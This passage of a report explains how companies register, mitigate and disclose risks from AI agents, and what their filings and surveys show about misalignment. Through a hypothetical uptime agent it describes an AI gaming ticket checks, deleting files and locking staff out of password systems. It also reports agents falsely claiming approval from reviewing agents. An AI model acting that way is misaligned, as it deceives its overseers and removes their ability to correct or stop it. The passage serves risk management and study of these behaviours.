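The engineer now has to choose safeguards. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories. At first they tried several arrangements, including one based on who carries out each safeguard, but settled on a structure that accommodated more of them. The taxonomy therefore doesn't tell a company which safeguards it can apply itself. The division below is a judgement based on the definitions of the subcategories:

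| MIT category | The deploying company can | Only the model's developer can |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Assign owners, manage the risk, protect staff who report problems | Decide when to stop training or withhold a model |
| Technical and security | Secure its own servers, put limits around the agent | Change what the model learns, protect the original weights |
| Operational process | Test on its own tickets, restrict access, introduce the agent in stages, monitor it, prepare for incidents | Choose the original training data, test the model during training |
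| Transparency and accountability | Document the agent, report incidents, give customers a way to complain | Publish the model's training and test results, give outside researchers deep access |

A company that downloads a model with open weights can also train it further, and has to protect its own copy of the weights. Huang and colleagues report that further training aimed at a model's weak points reduced failures and kept the model generally useful, but few companies that host a model themselves have anyone who could do this.

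A company controls more of the risk from its AI agents than people sometimes assume. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats the argument that many risks depend as much on the procedures and safeguards around a model as on the model itself. The argument is about AI developers, but it applies at least as well to a company whose agent can change every password.

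The best safeguard against the shortcuts is to fix what causes them. The company could keep each ticket open until the customer's service has worked for a day, which is harder to fake than a single automatic check. It should also have staff review deletions before they happen, because a reviewer who spots a shortcut the next morning can reopen the ticket but may not be able to recover a deleted file. The 95% in the calculation reduces the harm only if reviewers act in time to prevent or undo it.

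For the lockout, the company can make the backups read-only, remove the agent's permission to change passwords, and create the emergency login. It should also practise shutting the agent down, as Berkeley's profile recommends.

### Warning indicators and the residual risk

A warning indicator is something the company can measure before serious harm happens, and it needs a threshold and a response. A good indicator for shortcuts would be the number of tickets that customers reopen within a week. Zhang found agents that falsely claimed approval from other agents reviewing their work, so the company could also compare the approvals in the agent's reports with those in the approval system. For the lockout, one blocked attempt to change a password should be enough to suspend the agent while someone investigates.

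Some risk will remain, and Khoo and colleagues expect it to be significant for AI agents even after a company has adopted several safeguards. A named person or body has to accept this risk, and it shouldn't be the team whose project would suffer from a refusal. The head of infrastructure can reasonably accept four missed shortcuts a month. The board should decide whether to accept the risk of the lockout, because it could end the company and harm people who never agreed to the risk.

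The two finished rows might look like this:

| Field | Shortcuts | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A check that the agent can pass without doing the job | Authority to change passwords on a shared login system |
| Event | Agent closes a ticket by defeating its purpose | Staff can't stop the agent or regain access |
| Consequence | Short outage or recoverable loss of files | Permanent loss of data, ambulance service offline |
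| Owner | Head of infrastructure | Head of infrastructure |
| Rating | 82 a month, 4 after review (rate borrowed from a test) | No score, unacceptable if a credible route exists |
| Safeguards | Better check, review before deletion | Read-only backups, no password changes, emergency login, shutdown practice |
| Warning indicator | More than 20 reopened tickets a month | One blocked password change |
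| Residual risk accepted by | Head of infrastructure, for six months | Board, for six months |

The acceptance should also lapse whenever the company changes the model or its permissions. Otherwise, someone could switch the agent from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money. At Gray Swan's rates, the switch would increase the number of shortcuts from 82 to 1,256, but the register would still show that the head of infrastructure had accepted four.

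## What do companies report about these risks?

Risk registers are private, so outsiders rely on what companies publish and on surveys of their risk managers. Companies mention AI in their annual reports far more often than they did a few years ago, but they almost never mention misalignment or loss of control. Risk managers worry about AI agents that act against company policy, although this risk recently dropped out of the top five in a regular survey.

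### Thirty thousand American filings

Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its Risk Factors section, they must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. False or incomplete filings can lead to fines, lawsuits and criminal charges.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies and covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The search found about 110,000 matches. The researchers checked 385 of them at random, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They didn't measure how many mentions the search missed, so their totals are probably slightly low.

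The share of companies that mentioned AI under Risk Factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of these companies don't seem to consider AI central to their work. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse.

To find out what the companies were worried about, the researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk in the 2024 filings of 50 companies. Ten were the largest American technology companies and 20 were a random sample. The other 20 came at random from companies that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time and didn't describe it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence with one or more of four types of risk:

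| Type | Typical worry | Average sentences per filing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | New regulation, lawsuits, intellectual property | 11 |
| Competitive | Falling behind rivals, the cost of keeping up | 8 |
| Societal | Cyberattacks, fraud, bias, unreliable AI | 5 |
| Reputational | Damage to the company's name | 2 |

The averages can't be simple counts, because an average of 11 legal sentences across 50 filings would total 550, more than the researchers read. They may have counted a sentence once for each subcategory it fitted. The order of the four types is more believable than the averages.

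The researchers then sorted the societal risks using MIT's categories. Their breakdown lists no company under "AI pursuing its own goals" (MIT's main category for misalignment) or loss of human agency (which includes gradual loss of control). They also found nothing on dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks, but half of the companies mentioned cyberattacks or weapons.

Some companies may report these risks even though the result was zero out of 50. Even in a completely random sample of that size, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 6%. The filings also cover a period before most companies used AI agents, so newer filings may mention agents more often.

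Much of the wording was too general to be useful. Meta told investors that there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which is true of almost any technology. The largest technology companies also tended to blame societal risks on others, such as people who misuse a model or supply faulty data, and rarely acknowledged their own part.

### Where would a misbehaving agent be counted?

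The Conference Board, a think tank, has counted how many of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclose AI as a material risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives 83% for 2025. The earlier count included only filings available by 15 August 2025, which may explain some of the difference.

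The rise extends beyond the United States. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar change among large European companies since 2023, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) reports a rapid rise across the annual reports of UK-listed companies.

In the 2025 count of American companies, 38% cited reputational risk, the most common category, and 20% cited cybersecurity (Carrier Management, 2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, however, found fewer sentences about reputation than about any other risk.

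One of the two studies counted companies while the other counted sentences, and they also classified risks differently. *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure* (Morrison, 2025) explains that The Conference Board's reputational category consists mainly of problems with adopting AI and risks from AI that consumers use. The category is therefore named after a consequence, but it includes many sources and events that could lead to that consequence.

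Suppose the uptime agent's missing updates led to a breach of customers' data. The Conference Board might count a company's warning about this as reputational. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would probably label the warning societal if it described the agent's failure, and legal if it described the resulting lawsuits. Neither study's totals would show that an AI agent was involved.

### What the world's largest companies acknowledge

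*Unmitigated?*, published in October 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, covers more countries and more kinds of document. The researchers studied the world's 100 largest public companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, along with policies, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. They invited 178 companies to make corrections, but only 16 responded.

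GPT-5.2 labelled passages with MIT's 24 risk categories, then a person reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company could acknowledge a risk without describing any response to it.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. The companies that did acknowledge risks mostly chose familiar ones:

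| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 3.6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% |

The two companies that acknowledged misalignment as a risk both develop general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such developers among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk. None of the other 87 companies acknowledged misalignment, although nearly all of them use AI in their operations or products.

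These figures understate what AI developers publish about misalignment. The study excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, where a developer would normally report that a model had misbehaved in tests. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly listed when the researchers chose their sample.

Some cases may also be in another row of the table. A company worried about something like the uptime agent could write that AI "may not perform as expected", and a coder could reasonably label that a lack of robustness. But even if a few of those 18 companies had misalignment in mind, an outsider couldn't have known.

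The researchers compared the companies' statements with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, plausible range −0.54 to 0.28). The experts also rated how responsible different kinds of company were for dealing with each risk. They gave companies that deploy AI 4.7 out of 5 for multi-agent risks, but only 1% of the deployers among the largest 100 acknowledged these risks.

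Companies in more vulnerable sectors acknowledged more risks, but when the experts considered a company's sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, the company failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

### Safeguards without risks

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one safeguard against AI risks. Only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging any risk.

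The researchers had intended to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. *Unmitigated?* therefore doesn't give a percentage for how often companies linked safeguards to risks, or break the safeguards down by type.

Intel, for example, wrote that "Human oversight is key to minimising the risk of Generative AI", then discussed bias. Oversight could mean approving every action an AI takes or reading a sample of its answers once a month. A person approving every action could have stopped the uptime agent, while someone reading a monthly sample of its reports might have seen only that the server was running well.

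The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the main international attempt to standardise how companies report these risks. It supports a G7 code of conduct, and companies take part voluntarily. In the first round, which began in February 2025, 24 organisations submitted reports. Reviewers found the answers too general and hard to compare or verify.

Version 2.0, from May 2026, is better. It has structured questions instead of open-ended ones, separate questions for developers, application providers and deployers, and explicit questions about AI agents and systemic risks. In response to one question, organisations can describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

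However, organisations still aren't asked in version 2.0 which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. The researchers point out that a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks. For example, the hosting company with the server agent could truthfully report that it tests and monitors its agents and keeps people involved, without mentioning that the agent could lock out its staff.

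The researchers want all large companies to report on a small common set of risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role in AI. Companies would also have to link each safeguard to a risk. This needn't help attackers, because a company can name a risk without describing its defences. It also shouldn't add much work for companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which already have to list their safeguards and justify including or excluding each one.

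This proposal is modelled on climate reporting. After the UK required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because misalignment has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon, and even a simple rate of cheating depends heavily on the test. Companies required to report on misalignment might therefore add more stock phrases to their reports before they make their agents safer.

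### What risk managers worry about

Surveys can pick up worries that companies don't publish. Every quarter, the research firm Gartner asks several hundred risk managers, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks. Gartner (2026) defines these as highly uncertain risks that haven't yet substantially affected most organisations.

The behaviour of AI agents was in the top five for three quarters in a row:

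| Survey | People surveyed | Name of the risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 367 | Rogue agentic AI | 4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 337 | Agentic AI | 4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 316 | Agentic AI | 3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 308 | None | Not in the top five |

Gartner defines rogue agentic AI as AI that acts in ways not aligned with an organisation's policies, goals, ethical principles or legal requirements, according to Accounting Times' *Risk leaders concerned about low economic growth for second straight quarter* (2026). This is very close to what IBM calls misaligned actions. Marks (2026), in *AI & Information Integrity Emerge as Top Enterprise Risks*, quotes almost the same definition for the following quarter, when Gartner had dropped the word "rogue". HCAMag's *What are the top emerging risks for businesses today?* implies that agentic AI ranked third in the second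 quarter, because it gives the positions of the other four risks and only third place is left.

None of these top fives included loss of control under that name, but Gartner's comments on agents come close to it. In February, Gartner's Gamika Takkar said that human intervention becomes harder as agents gain autonomy, and in August Gartner described agentic AI as systems that operate "beyond organizational oversight".

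According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*, the top five in the third quarter were:

1. AI discovering cyber vulnerabilities
2. Geopolitical shocks to energy supplies
3. AI strategy miscalculation
4. Losing out to competitors that use AI
5. Employees being unprepared for AI

Agentic AI dropped out of the top five emerging risks, but managers probably still worry about agents, because the intrusion at Hugging Face happened in the same quarter. Two new risks entered the top five, and agentic AI may now be sixth. Some managers may also no longer consider it "emerging" because their companies already have to deal with it.

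Managers may also be reporting some of this worry under the new categories. Gibson (2026) explains in *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* that strategy miscalculation includes choosing unsuitable uses for AI and moving ahead with it before the organisation can manage it. A manager whose company put an agent in charge of its servers too early could reasonably choose this category.

The rankings show how much managers worry about each risk relative to their other concerns, including energy prices. They don't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave or how much damage it would do.

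### What silence in a filing can show

A company that doesn't mention misalignment in its annual report may still have it in its risk register. Pogorelec reports that in a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, 54% said their organisations recorded AI both as its own entry and within other entries, and another 23% said it was recorded only as its own entry. At least 77% had AI somewhere in the register, while an estimated 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk. The two samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many companies record AI risks they don't publish. The survey doesn't show how many of the entries concern misalignment.

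Companies write filings for investors, so the filings leave out much of the harm that researchers worry about. The hosting company could accurately describe what its investors would lose in a lockout and barely mention the much larger loss to its customers and insurers.

Lee observes in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that lawyers draft risk factors defensively and often compare them with those of similar companies. This encourages companies to copy each other. While no competitor mentions misalignment, leaving it out looks normal. If a few large companies started to mention it, hundreds might follow within two years without changing how they manage their agents. Copying may explain some of the rise from 12% to 83% in the S&P 500, so a mention can be as hard to interpret as an omission.

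A company may also have told someone in private. The incident reports that California requires from AI developers, for instance, aren't public.

Eleven of the 13 large AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only two acknowledged misalignment, so general secrecy can't fully explain why so few mentioned misalignment. The law probably explains part of the difference, because many countries ban discrimination and victims can sue, while few laws mention misalignment. Developers may also think misalignment matters less to investors, or prefer to discuss it in documents about particular models.

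Some boards may not know enough about AI to ask about these risks. Only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in AI in 2025, compared with 27% for cybersecurity, according to PR Newswire. Directors can know about AI without listing it as an expertise, but the gap may help explain why companies write much more about hackers than about their own AI agents.

A company's silence about a risk is most revealing after an incident. If its agent has deleted a customer's database and the only risks discussed in its next annual report are hackers and copyright, the company can't say the risk was purely theoretical. Either it decided the incident was too small to matter to investors, or the people who wrote the report never heard about it.
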